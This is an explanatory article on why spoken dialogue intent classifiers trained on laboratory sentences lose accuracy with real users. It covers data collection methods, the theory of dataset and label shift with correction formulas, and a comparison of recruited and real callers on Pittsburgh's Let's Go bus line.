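# Why intent classifiers in spoken dialogue systems lose accuracy when they move from laboratory data to real users

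## What an intent classifier does and where its training sentences come from

A spoken dialogue system is a program that people use by talking to it, for example to set an alarm or check a bank balance. Its intent classifier assigns each utterance (whatever the speaker says in a single turn) an intent, which is a label for what the speaker wants, chosen from a list that the designers fixed beforehand. "Yes, go on" might get the intent "affirm", and "what number comes next?" might get "ask-number". The system acts on the label, so a wrong label usually leads to a wrong or baffling reply.

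Designers have to train and test the classifier before the system has users, so they use laboratory data, which are sentences that they write themselves or get from crowd workers, recruited subjects or language models. Field data are what people say when they use the deployed system for their own purposes. The classifier usually scores lower on field data, partly because of how people produce the laboratory sentences.

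### From the microphone to the reply

When a user says "Wake me tomorrow at 6", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026), a speech detector extracts the part of the microphone signal that contains speech. If the extract starts too late, the rest of the system never receives the word "wake". A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. The intent classifier assigns that text the intent "set-alarm", while a companion model extracts the details, here the time. A dialogue manager then decides whether to set the alarm, ask a question, or check that it has the request right. Finally, the system builds a reply, often from a template with a gap for the time, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Some designs use a single model to go from sound to intent, but *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues,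 2024) describes a separate recogniser and classifier as the conventional arrangement.

One component's mistake becomes the next component's input. In *End-to-End Evaluation of a Spoken Dialogue System for Learning Basic Mathematics*, Okur, Fuentes Alba and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the recogniser, classifier and dialogue manager of a children's game together, as well as studying the classifier alone.

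As a safeguard, the recogniser in many systems computes a confidence in its own transcript. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three confidence thresholds. Below the lowest, the system rejects the utterance ("I'm sorry, I didn't understand that"). Above the first threshold it asks for explicit confirmation, above the second it repeats in passing what it understood, and above the third it acts without confirmation. This catches some misheard words, but it does little when the classifier mislabels a correctly transcribed utterance, because confidence in the transcript is then high.

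### How the classifier picks a label

In a common design, a pretrained language model converts the utterance $u$ into a list of numbers $h$. Each intent $c$ on the list has its own weights $w_c$ and offset $b_c$, which give it a score $s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The classifier then turns the scores of all $N$ intents into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_k}}$$

The classifier outputs the intent with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the language model too, until the classifier assigns high probabilities to the correct labels for the training sentences.

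The probabilities add up to one over the list, so some intent always has the highest probability, even when the speaker wants something that no designer planned for. Such an utterance is called out-of-scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) gives the example "how are my sports teams doing", put to an assistant with 150 intents, none of them about sports results. Designers can give out-of-scope utterances a separate label with its own training examples, or have the system refuse whenever the highest probability falls below a threshold.

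A trained classifier of this sort can be small. Atuhurra and colleagues report that ConveRT, a sentence encoder built for dialogue, takes up 56 megabytes. Developers can instead prompt a large language model by listing the intents in its instructions, perhaps with a few example sentences, and asking for one label. Both kinds are in use in 2026. Jurafsky and Martin still say that most systems use supervised training on labelled sentences, while *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) applies large audio language models, which accept speech as input, to the task. A prompted model needs few or no training sentences, but its developers still need sentences to test it on, and before launch those come from the same places as training sentences.

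### The measures

Suppose a test set holds 100 utterances, 90 with the intent "affirm" and 10 with "ask-number". The classifier labels every "affirm" correctly but mistakes five of the "ask-number" utterances for "affirm".

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all utterances with the correct label | 95 of 100, or 95% |
| Recall | Share of one intent's utterances that the classifier labels correctly | 100% for "affirm", 50% for "ask-number" |
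| Precision | Share of the utterances under one label that belong there | 95% for "affirm" (90 of 95), 100% for "ask-number" |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$ | 0.97 for "affirm", 0.67 for "ask-number" |
| Macro-averaged F1 | Mean of the intents' F1 scores, each intent counting equally | 0.82 |
| Micro-averaged F1 | F1 over all decisions pooled, each utterance counting equally | 0.95 |

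When every utterance gets exactly one label, micro-averaged F1 over all intents equals accuracy. The two averages differ here by 13 points for the same classifier because its poor performance on the rare intent barely affects the micro average. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average it is and what share of the test utterances belongs to each intent.

Word error rate is the number of words the recogniser substituted, inserted or deleted, divided by the number of words the person spoke. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives an example from a telephone call in which "left the portable phone upstairs last night" became "love to portable form of stores last night". The whole utterance had 13 words, and the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the word error rate was 10/13,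 or 76.9%. The measure gives "Tuesday" and "of" equal weight, so it is only a loose guide to how many intents the classifier will get wrong because of these errors. A single misheard word also raises the rate more in a short answer, reaching 100% in a one-word reply.

Cross-validation is a way of testing when data are scarce. As described in Hockenmaier's *Lecture 6* for a course on language processing, the developer splits the data into n equal sets and runs n experiments, each time testing on one set and training on all the others. With 2,000 sentences and ten sets, every run trains on 1,800 sentences and tests on 200, and the developer reports the average result.

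### Where the sentences come from

The cheapest source of training sentences is the design team. For Kid Space, an Intel game in which children practise arithmetic with a cartoon bear, Okur, Sahay and Nachman (2022), in *NLU for Game-based Learning in Real*, created at least 20 sentences for every intent, including those they expected to hear very rarely. A classifier cannot learn an intent from two examples, but a minimum like this makes rare intents more common in the training data than in real use. Datasets collected from crowd workers often give every intent the same number of sentences. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* has 100 training sentences for each of its 150 intents, although people ask an assistant to send a text more often than they ask it to change its language.

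In *Data Collection for a Production Dialogue System*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) print the instructions they gave crowd workers (people who do small paid jobs online) for a banking assistant with 47 intents. In a scenario job, the worker imagines having a Siri-like app for a bank account, reads a situation ("You want to ask about the balance of your bank account") and writes "5 creative ways" of asking. In a paraphrasing job, the worker gets a finished sentence, "What is the balance of my bank account?", and rewords it in five creative ways. A real customer only has to ask once and has no reason to be creative. Some versions of the instructions also tell the worker to name a particular account, employer or period.

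Asking crowd workers for variety enlarges the vocabulary. The most forceful way to ask is a taboo list, which bars workers from using words that earlier workers overused. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023) compares two crowdsourced collections of similar size, 5,649 and 5,941 sentences. The one collected without taboo words contains 946 different words, and the one collected with them contains 1,487. The Kid Space designers also added variation to make their classifier more robust. Whether the extra words help depends on whether users say them, and a taboo list removes the ordinary words that most people would use first.

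The examples on the instruction page also affect the sentences workers write. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, collected 2,600 paraphrases under 13 sets of conditions. They found that workers shown examples with only a few words swapped stayed much closer to the original sentence than workers shown examples that also changed the sentence structure.

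Recruited subjects come closer to real use because they hold a conversation, but they pursue goals that someone else has assigned. In the data collection for *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016), each user received a description of a place to find, such as a Chinese restaurant in the north, and typed sentences to find it. No user in such a study is undecided or wants something that the description leaves out. Several workers contributed to each dialogue, one turn each, and the researchers noticed that they seemed to learn from the earlier turns and correct one another. This makes the data tidier, but it probably also makes the users sound more alike than strangers would.

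That study also had no working system for people to talk to, so a human operator played the part, a method called Wizard-of-Oz. *Frames* (2017) is a collection of such dialogues, which 12 participants wrote over 20 days. The researchers chose text partly to avoid speech recognition noise, so the training data has no examples of misheard words. Operators can also give themselves away by sounding human. *CRWIZ* (2020), a tool for running these sessions with crowd workers, offers the operator ready-made replies, which help the other participant keep believing they are talking to a machine.

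Typing alone does not seem to make sentences longer. In *The Lab vs The Crowd*, Lopes, Chiyah Garcia and Hastie (2020) ran one task, an emergency on an offshore energy platform, in two ways. Subjects from a university campus spoke to a robot or smart speaker that a researcher secretly controlled, and crowd workers typed to each other in a chat room. The spoken turns averaged 4.37 words and the typed ones 4.56. The crowd workers were typing against the clock with a partner waiting, and wrote things like "Quadcopter 1 go inspect." A likelier reason for longer training sentences is that they are written outside any conversation, so each has to make sense by itself. A designer or paraphraser writes out the full question, whereas a user who has just heard "which account?" can answer "savings". For a home version of Kid Space, Okur, Sahay and colleagues (2023), in *Inspecting Spoken Language Understanding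 from Kids for Basic Math Learning at Home*, counted 4.5 words per sentence in the prepared data and 2.3 per utterance from the children.

Language models now write some of the training sentences. Marceau, Belbahar and colleagues (2022), most of them at the National Bank of Canada, proposed using machine-generated paraphrases to make a dialogue system good enough for its first real users. Cegin and colleagues gave ChatGPT nearly the same task as crowd workers ("Rephrase an original question or statement 5 times") and told it that it was a crowd worker earning a living. Its sentences were longer on average than the human ones and avoided slang and faulty grammar. About one in twenty was odd, usually because it was too formal. For example, a request for the bank's location became "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?", though the odd wording was partly due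 to the prompt, which banned certain words in that run.

All these methods start from the list of intents. Someone writes a scenario, a seed sentence or a task for each intent, so the collection contains requests that the system can handle. Users do not know the list, and although designers can add out-of-scope examples, as the Kid Space team did, they have to guess what people will ask for.

### Why cross-validation can look excellent

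Paraphrasing produces groups of closely related sentences. One of Jiang and colleagues' workers turned "How long has EECS 280 been offered for?" into the same question without the "for". If the first version is in the training data and the second is in the test data, the classifier has in effect been trained on the test sentence. When sentences are split at random into ten sets and one set is held out for testing, a test sentence with one such near-duplicate will have it in the training data about nine times in ten.

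Cegin and colleagues examined a crowdsourced collection of 5,649 sentences that came from 30 seed sentences, three for each of ten intents, or about 188 paraphrases per seed. If the collection is split randomly into ten parts and one is held out for testing, the classifier is tested on roughly 19 paraphrases of each seed after training on the other 169. Removing exact duplicates does little to reduce this overlap. Jiang and colleagues found that only 1% to 13% of paraphrases were duplicates, depending on the conditions, and a paraphrase that only drops the word "for" would not count as one.

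Careful researchers split the data by person. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* keeps all of a worker's in-scope sentences in the same set, since otherwise the training and test data would be "unrealistically similar". Lopes and colleagues trained on all subjects but one and tested on the remaining subject. Splitting this way stops a person's pet phrases from carrying over from training to test, but the two sets still share whatever the people had in common, including the seed sentences, the instructions and the intent list. They also have the same mix of intents, and if everyone typed, neither set contains speech recognition errors.

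A high cross-validated score is therefore a fair estimate only of how the classifier would do on more sentences from the same kind of people following the same instructions. Testing it more broadly requires other data. Kang and colleagues built their test set mainly from real customers' queries, which they could take from their banking assistant's logs because it was already running.

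## How a change in the data lowers accuracy: the theory

Field data usually differ from laboratory data in several ways at once, and each difference lowers accuracy in its own way. To distinguish these differences, we can treat each labelled utterance as a random draw of a pair $(x,y)$, where $x$ is the utterance and $y$ is its intent. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of each possible pair, such as the utterance "okay" with the intent "affirm". *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, also called distribution shift, as any difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data.

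There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first split follows the speaker, who has an intent and then puts it into words. $p(y)$ is the intent mix, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes how people word a given intent. The second split follows an annotator, who reads an utterance and then labels it, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label for a given utterance.

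### Four changes

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mix | $p(y)$ | Designers write 20 sentences each for "affirm" and "ask-number", but children say yes ten times as often as they ask for a number |
| Wording within an intent | $p(x \mid y)$ | Crowd workers write "What is the balance of my savings account?", but customers often say just "savings" |
| Meaning of a label | $p(y \mid x)$ | Designers label "maybe" as "affirm", but the people who annotate the field recordings label it "deny" |
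| New intent | $p(y)$ is zero in training and above zero in use | A customer asks a banking assistant where to park |

Papers use the names for these changes inconsistently, so anyone comparing papers has to check the formula as well as the name. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses "label shift" for a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) instead uses "label shift" for a change in $p(y \mid x)$. Its example is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

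The four changes also overlap mathematically, because both splits describe the same joint distribution. Lipton and colleagues point out that if more people have pneumonia, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, although the disease causes coughing as often as before. In the same way, when "ask-number" becomes more common, the most probable label for an ambiguous utterance such as "another one" changes. A change in the meaning of a label is the change that remains after allowing for the new mix and the new wording. It makes the old training labels wrong, so adding more sentences with those labels makes the classifier worse.

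Some utterances can reasonably be labelled in more than one way. If a customer asks a banking assistant "Can I afford a new phone?", an annotator could treat the question as new wording for an old intent, asking for the balance, or as a new intent, asking for financial advice. The customer may well have wanted the balance, but the test set records only the annotator's reading. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) lists intent classification among the tasks whose causal direction depends on how the data were collected. The intent comes first when a crowd worker is given an intent and writes a sentence for it, but the text comes first when an annotator labels a recording. Moving from laboratory to field data often reverses this order, so part of a measured loss in accuracy may come from the labelling.

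Theorists prefer to study one change at a time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that changes in both factors at once are rarer than single changes and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". The claim about rarity does not fit dialogue systems well. In Kid Space, the children's speech differed from the designers' sentences in both intent mix and wording. In *RLSbench*, a set of tests for classifiers under changing data, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) take a more realistic view and expect real data to violate any single-change assumption to some degree. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, the share of infected people changed at the same time as their ages, their treatment and the virus itself.

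### Accuracy as share times recall

A classifier is right when its output $\hat{y}$ equals the true intent $y$. Adding up the probability of this over all intents gives

$$A = P(\hat{y}=y) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(\hat{y}=y \mid y) = \sum_y p_y\, r_y$$

where $p_y$ is the share of utterances with intent $y$ and $r_y$ is the classifier's recall for that intent. Accuracy is therefore an average of the recalls, weighted by the intent mix.

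For the earlier test set of 90 "affirm" and 10 "ask-number" utterances, this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. If users express the two intents equally often, in the same words as before, accuracy falls to 75% with no change in either recall. Lipton and colleagues prove that recall stays the same because the classifier's output depends on the intent only through the words. If users word an intent as before, the classifier makes the same errors on it at the same rates. Macro-averaged F1 also falls, from 0.82 to 0.73, because precision, unlike recall, depends on how common each intent is.

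Now let $p_y$ be the laboratory shares and $q_y$ the field shares, with recalls $r_y^L$ and $r_y^F$. The difference in accuracy splits into two parts:

$$A_F - A_L = \underbrace{\sum_y (q_y - p_y)\, r_y^L}_{\text{intent mix}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q_y\,(r_y^F - r_y^L)}_{\text{recall within intents}}$$

The intent-mix part is negative when users favour intents that the classifier finds hard. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) warns of this case, in which the classes with more errors become more common. But the part can also be positive, as in this invented example:

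| Intent | Laboratory share | Field share | Laboratory recall | Field recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "affirm" | 50% | 80% | 96% | 90% |
| "ask-number" | 50% | 20% | 84% | 70% |

Accuracy falls from 90% in the laboratory to 86% in the field. The change in intent mix raises accuracy by 3.6 points, because users mostly say yes and the classifier is good at recognising yes, but lower recall reduces it by 7.6 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would underestimate how much worse the classifier had become at recognising each intent.

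The split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the recalls first and the mix second gives −10 points for recall and +6 for the mix, with the same total of −4. Neither order is more correct, so a careful analysis gives both splits or their average. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) takes a similar approach to a different pair of factors, $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$. It changes one while holding the other fixed, then adds up the steps.

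Macro-averaged recall, the plain average of the intents' recalls, avoids the question of order because it does not depend on the mix of intents. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) interprets it as the accuracy the classifier would have if every class were equally common. In the example, it falls from 90% to 80%. But an intent with three field utterances counts as much as one with 3,000, so a single mistake on a rare intent can change the average noticeably.

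The recall part combines several causes, including speech recognition errors, new wording and new labelling habits. It can be negative even if the classifier handles every phrase as well as before. Suppose the laboratory sentences for "check-balance" are mostly full questions with a few one-word answers, and the classifier is weaker on one-word answers. If customers mostly give one-word answers, recall for the intent falls. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term subpopulation shift for cases like this, where the test data come from only part of the range covered in training.

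New intents need a separate term, since they have no laboratory recall. A classifier that cannot refuse an utterance will misclassify every one whose intent is missing from its list. If these make up a share $s$ of field utterances, overall accuracy is $(1-s)$ times the accuracy on the rest. At $s = 10\%$, the 86% in the example falls to about 77%.

### Why short utterances suffer more

A classifier's probabilities combine the evidence in the user's words with how often each intent appeared in the training data. When the words provide little evidence, the prediction depends mostly on those frequencies.

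Suppose there are only two intents, "affirm" and "ask-number", and every word in a certain utterance is twice as likely under "affirm". In the training data "affirm" is three times as common as "ask-number", so the odds are 3:1 before the first word. In the field they are 1:3. If the words are independent of one another within each intent, each word multiplies the odds by two:

| Words in the utterance | Odds for "affirm" with the training mix | Odds for "affirm" with the field mix |
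|---|---|---|
| None | 3:1 | 1:3 |
| One | 6:1 | 2:3 |
| Two | 12:1 | 4:3 |
| Five | 96:1 | about 11:1 |

After one word, the classifier chooses "affirm" with some confidence, but "ask-number" is the better choice in the field. The classifier labels about 40% of these one-word utterances correctly, whereas one that used the field mix would label about 60% correctly. After two words, both mixes lead to the same label. After five, the classifier is still overconfident, but the label is not in doubt.

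Longer utterances have less protection in practice than the table suggests, because the table relies on the strong assumption that words are independent. In "yes yes yes" the second and third words add almost nothing to the first, and five words that carry the same evidence may count for little more than one. A short utterance can withstand the change in mix if its evidence is strong. If "yes" is 100 times as likely under "affirm", the odds in favour of "affirm" after that one word are 300:1 with the training mix and 33:1 with the field mix. The change puts utterances with weak evidence at risk, such as "okay", "that one" or "five", whose meaning depends on what the system has just asked. These are common in dialogue but rare in collections of self-contained written sentences.

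Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the same effect with numerical data instead of words. In their example, two classes form overlapping bell curves. The classes are equally common in the training data, but one makes up 80% of the test data, so the best dividing line moves towards the rarer class. Only cases between the old line and the new one should change label, and in those cases the evidence was weak.

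### Vocabulary size and unseen words

When wording changes, the rate of unseen words affects the classifier more directly than vocabulary size (the number of different words in a collection). The rate of unseen words is the share of words in the field data, counting repeats, that never occur in the training sentences.

Field utterances can have a smaller vocabulary than the training sentences and still have a high rate of unseen words. For example, the training sentences might contain 1,000 different words and the field utterances only 300. If all 300 are among the 1,000, the rate of unseen words is zero. But if 30 of them are slang that no designer wrote down, and users say them often, one field word in ten might be unseen.

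Vocabulary size also grows with the amount of text, quickly at first and then more slowly. Five thousand training sentences of 4.5 words contain 22,500 words, while a thousand field utterances of 2.3 words contain 2,300. The smaller collection would have fewer different words even if the same people had produced both. For a fair comparison, a researcher can draw random sentences from the larger collection until they total 2,300 words, count the different words, and average the count over repeated draws. Cegin and colleagues could skip this step when they compared vocabularies with and without taboo words, because the two collections were similar in size. The rate of unseen words does not grow with the size of the field sample, but it falls as the training collection grows.

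An unseen word does more damage in a short utterance because it leaves the classifier fewer familiar words, or none if the utterance is a single word. Longer utterances are more likely to contain an unseen word, but they nearly always contain familiar words too. If 5% of field words are unseen and they occur independently, about 23% of five-word utterances contain at least one, compared with 5% of one-word utterances.

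If a classifier is built on a pretrained language model, a word missing from the classifier's training data may still have appeared in the pretraining text. Even if no designer used "yep", the model has probably learned to represent it much like "yes". Words that are in the training data can also lead to errors. If "number" occurs there only under "ask-number", the classifier may give that label to "wrong number", which the child meant as "deny". The rate of unseen words is zero in this case, so a low rate does not rule out a change in wording.

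### Correcting for a new intent mix

If only the intent mix has changed, developers can repair the classifier's output without retraining it. The standard formula appears in Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It multiplies each intent's probability by the ratio of its field share to its training share, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

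$$p_F(y \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{q_y}{p_y}\, p_L(y \mid x)}{\sum_k \dfrac{q_k}{p_k}\, p_L(k \mid x)}$$

In the one-word example, the classifier gives "affirm" a probability of 6/7 and "ask-number" 1/7. In the field, "affirm" is a third as common as in the training data, and "ask-number" is three times as common. Multiplying the probabilities by these ratios gives 2/7 and 3/7, which rescale to 40% and 60%, so the classifier now chooses "ask-number".

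Saerens and colleagues tested this on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up only 20%. Accuracy rose in all three:

| Data | No correction | Correction with an estimated mix | Correction with the true mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
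| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |

The breast cancer classifier gained least from the correction, probably because its measurements separate the classes well, as five words of evidence do. The correction improves total accuracy by favouring the classes that have become more common, so recall for the others can fall. A developer who cares most about a rare intent, such as a call for help, may not want the correction.

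The field mix is usually unknown, because logged utterances have no labels. Counting the classifier's own outputs does not solve this, since the outputs contain its mistakes. Lipton and colleagues use the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to utterances of each true intent, which developers can measure on held-out laboratory data. Take the classifier that recognises every "affirm" but mistakes half of the "ask-number" utterances for "affirm". Suppose it labels 70% of the field utterances "affirm". If $a$ is the true share of "affirm", then

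$$0.70 = 1 \times a + 0.5 \times (1-a)$$

so $a$ is 0.4. "Ask-number" makes up 60% of the field data, twice what the raw outputs suggest. With more intents, there is one such equation for each label. The idea is old: Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

Three conditions have to hold. The wording of each intent must stay the same, every intent in the field must occur in the training data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. Invertible means that the classifier's outputs differ enough between intents for the equations to have a single solution. The classifier can otherwise be biased or inaccurate, but a poor one makes the estimate unstable. In the example, a one-point error in the 70% shifts the estimate by two points. If the classifier recognised only 5% of "ask-number" utterances, the same error would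 shift it by 20 points.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the training mix, corrects the probabilities for every field utterance, averages them to get a new mix, and repeats until the mix stops changing. On an artificial dataset where the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%, but the two led to nearly the same accuracy. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), these are still the two leading approaches. EM relies on calibrated probabilities, meaning that the classifier should be right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Recalibrating does not always achieve this. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that after temperature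 scaling, a common way to adjust overconfident probabilities, the average predicted probabilities still differed from the true class shares.

These methods make it easier to justify the equal numbers of sentences per intent in many training sets. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers when developers can choose their examples and know nothing about the field mix, because a later correction is then always possible. Leaving out that correction is a mistake, but correcting when the mix has not changed can slightly reduce accuracy. Saerens and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9% on artificial data, and they recommend first testing whether the mix has changed by more than chance would explain.

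### When the correction fails

A change in wording can look like a change in the mix of intents. Suppose that the field data still contain 90% "affirm" and 10% "ask-number", but children say yes in new ways, and recall for "affirm" falls from 100% to 90%. The classifier now labels 86% of the utterances "affirm". With the laboratory confusion matrix, the equation estimates the true share of "affirm" at 72%. The correction would then nearly triple the weight of "ask-number", whose share has not changed, and misclassify more yeses as requests for a number.

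Lipton and colleagues suggest checking whether the laboratory data, reweighted to the estimated mix of intents, resemble the unlabelled field data. Often they will not, because real users give short answers and use slang. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) explicitly models a limited change in wording. It allows the class shares and a few input features, which could include utterance length, to change together, as long as the distribution of the other features, given the class and those few, stays fixed. But the proof that this approach has a unique answer requires the other features to be only weakly correlated, and the words of a sentence are strongly correlated.

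A rough correction may still help when the wording changes only moderately. For *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues combined natural changes within classes with artificial changes in the class mix, in 560 pairs of training and test data. Popular methods for adapting a classifier to new data often did worse than no adaptation when the mix changed severely. Balancing the classes during training and reweighting the final outputs often improved these methods by 2 to 10 points, and made less than half a point of difference when the mix had not changed. However, only one of the 14 underlying datasets is text, and its task is to detect toxic comments.

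New intents cause a different failure. Suppose the field data contain 40% "affirm", 40% "ask-number" and 20% requests that the designers did not plan for, and the classifier labels all of those requests "affirm". It then gives that label to 80% of the utterances, and the equation estimates the share of "affirm" at 60%, which counts every unplanned request as "affirm". Knowing the true shares would not help, because the formula can only reweight intents that the classifier already has.

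In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) showed when the share of a new class can still be determined. One sufficient condition is that each known intent has some utterances that occur with no other intent, old or new. If "yes please" is such an utterance for "affirm", and it makes up 10% of laboratory "affirm" utterances and 4% of all field utterances, then "affirm" makes up 40% of field utterances. Subtracting the shares of all known intents from 100% gives the share of the new intent. In their experiments, errors added up over many classes and this simple version grossly underestimated the new class, so they developed a method that estimates the known classes together. That method still assumes that users word the known intents as they did in the laboratory. If children at home say "yeah" instead of "yes please", the estimated share of "affirm"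 will be too low, and the difference will be attributed to a new intent.

Labelling a random sample of field utterances by hand avoids both failures, but it is possible only after launch. With 200 labelled utterances, the standard error of the estimated share is about two percentage points for an intent with a 10% share, and the annotators can also mark new wording and new intents.

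## Recruited callers and real callers on the same telephone system

The most direct way to measure how much worse a spoken dialogue system performs outside the laboratory is to have recruited subjects and real users talk to the same system. Researchers can rarely do this. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) points out that universities have systems but few real users, while companies such as Amazon and Google have the users but cannot share the recordings. The main exception is Let's Go, a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. In one comparison on this line, recruited subjects completed 81% of their calls and real callers 67%. In another, which tested systems from several research teams, the gap ranged from 3 to 25 percentage points depending on the system.

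### A bus line with real callers

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Let's Go to study speech interfaces for elderly people and non-native speakers. In autumn 2004 the managers of Pittsburgh's bus authority phoned the experimental system and decided it could answer their customers when no operator was on duty. It opened to the public in March 2005 and answered calls in the evenings and at night, about 40 on a weeknight and 60 on a weekend night. Until then, callers at those hours had heard a recording telling them to call back later. According to Eskenazi and colleagues, the service ran for 11 years and produced more than 170,000 dialogues, which anyone can download.

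To look up a bus, the system needs a departure stop, a destination and a time, and the caller can also give a route number. Most of the caller's turns therefore supply one of these details or answer a yes-or-no question such as "Going to airport. Did I get that right?"

Paid subjects want to finish the task, so a "yes" in laboratory data can mean that the subject wants to move on, even when the system has misunderstood. In a restaurant dialogue that Eskenazi and colleagues reprint, a paid subject asks for Eritrean food, the system asks whether "any kind of food" is right, and the subject says yes. The researchers made up an alternative ending to show what they would expect from a real user, who objects, repeats the request and explains what Eritrean food is like.

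*Let's Go Public!* (Raux, Langner and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team made the system more cautious before opening it to the public. They replaced an open-ended conversation with a fixed series of questions and a confirmation after each answer. Because nobody had yet answered the new questions, the team generated artificial sentences from simple templates and used them to train the recogniser's language model (the part that estimates which word sequences are likely).

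In the first three weeks the word error rate was 68%. The same recognition engine and acoustic models had error rates of 17% with native speakers and 43% with non-native speakers under more controlled conditions. Some people called from the street or from rooms with a loud television or a crying baby, and some talked to other people during the call. Excluding turns that contained no speech meant for the system lowered the rate only to 60%. The earlier figures are only loosely comparable, because the dialogue and the language model had changed as well as the callers.

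In those three weeks, the system extracted no meaning or got at least one detail wrong in 55% of turns, or 48% with non-speech turns excluded. This measure is closer to intent accuracy, but it counts mistaken stop names as errors, so an intent classifier alone would have done better. The researchers had no matching figure from recruited subjects on the public version.

### The same version, two groups of callers

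For *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (2007), Ai, Raux and colleagues wanted to run a typical laboratory study, so they surveyed 15 published experiments and copied what most of them did. They recruited 39 native speakers of American English from the University of Pittsburgh, brought them to a laboratory with a landline phone, and paid them whether or not they succeeded. Each subject practised for two minutes and then made three calls with assigned tasks, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 p.m. The instructions showed places on maps and times as graphics to avoid influencing the subjects' wording.

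The researchers excluded calls in which a subject attempted several tasks at once, which left 102 dialogues. They compared these with 200 dialogues from members of the public, recorded on two weekdays and two weekend days. Both groups used the same version of Let's Go.

| | Recruited subjects | Real callers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 102 | 200 |
| Task completion | 80.7% | 67% |
| First utterances with only background noise | 2% | 20% |
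| Words per turn, turns per call | More | Fewer |
| Speaking rate | Faster | Slower |
| Interruptions, help requests, use of the phone's keys | Fewer | More |
| Typical opening | A departure place or destination | A route number |

The standard error of the 14-point gap in completion is about 5 points if the calls are treated as independent, and somewhat larger otherwise, because each subject made up to three calls. One of the three tasks required changing buses, which the system was not designed to handle. Subjects still completed a larger share of their calls than the public did, so easy assignments probably do not explain the gap.

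Completion is a generous measure of success. Ai and colleagues used the system's logs and counted a call as complete if the system collected enough information to search the timetable and then reported a result, even if it had misheard the destination. Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006) checked recordings from the line's first year for *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* and found that only 79% of complete dialogues had succeeded. If that share still held, about 53% of the real callers got what they needed. Nobody checked whether the share was the same for recruited callers, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than 14 points.

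Noise fits no intent, so an intent classifier that cannot reject it can reach at most 98% accuracy on these opening turns with the subjects and 80% with the public. A speech detector or a label for noise would recover some of the difference, but developers who test in a quiet room are unlikely to notice that they need either.

Recruited and real callers opened their calls differently partly because of the tasks the recruited subjects were assigned. Ai and colleagues gave subjects two places and a time, and subjects often began with one of the places. Many real callers already knew which bus they wanted and only wanted to know when it was coming. The two groups therefore differed in their mix of intents as much as in their wording, and more varied phrasing from the subjects would not have supplied the missing requests.

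Subjects and real callers supplied information equally often, and the system asked both groups for details and confirmations equally often. Ai and colleagues concluded that the dialogues had a similar overall structure. This similarity applies to the broad pattern. Subjects gave more yes-or-no answers, and real callers produced more turns that the system could not place in either of its two main categories, giving information and answering yes or no. A fixed series of questions also leaves callers little room to change the structure.

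The recogniser's average confidence and the share of turns it rejected showed no significant difference either. Ai and colleagues warned against concluding that recognition was equally good, because both measures came from the recogniser itself. To check these measures, people have to transcribe the calls by hand, as they did for the next comparison on the bus line.

### Three systems, tested twice

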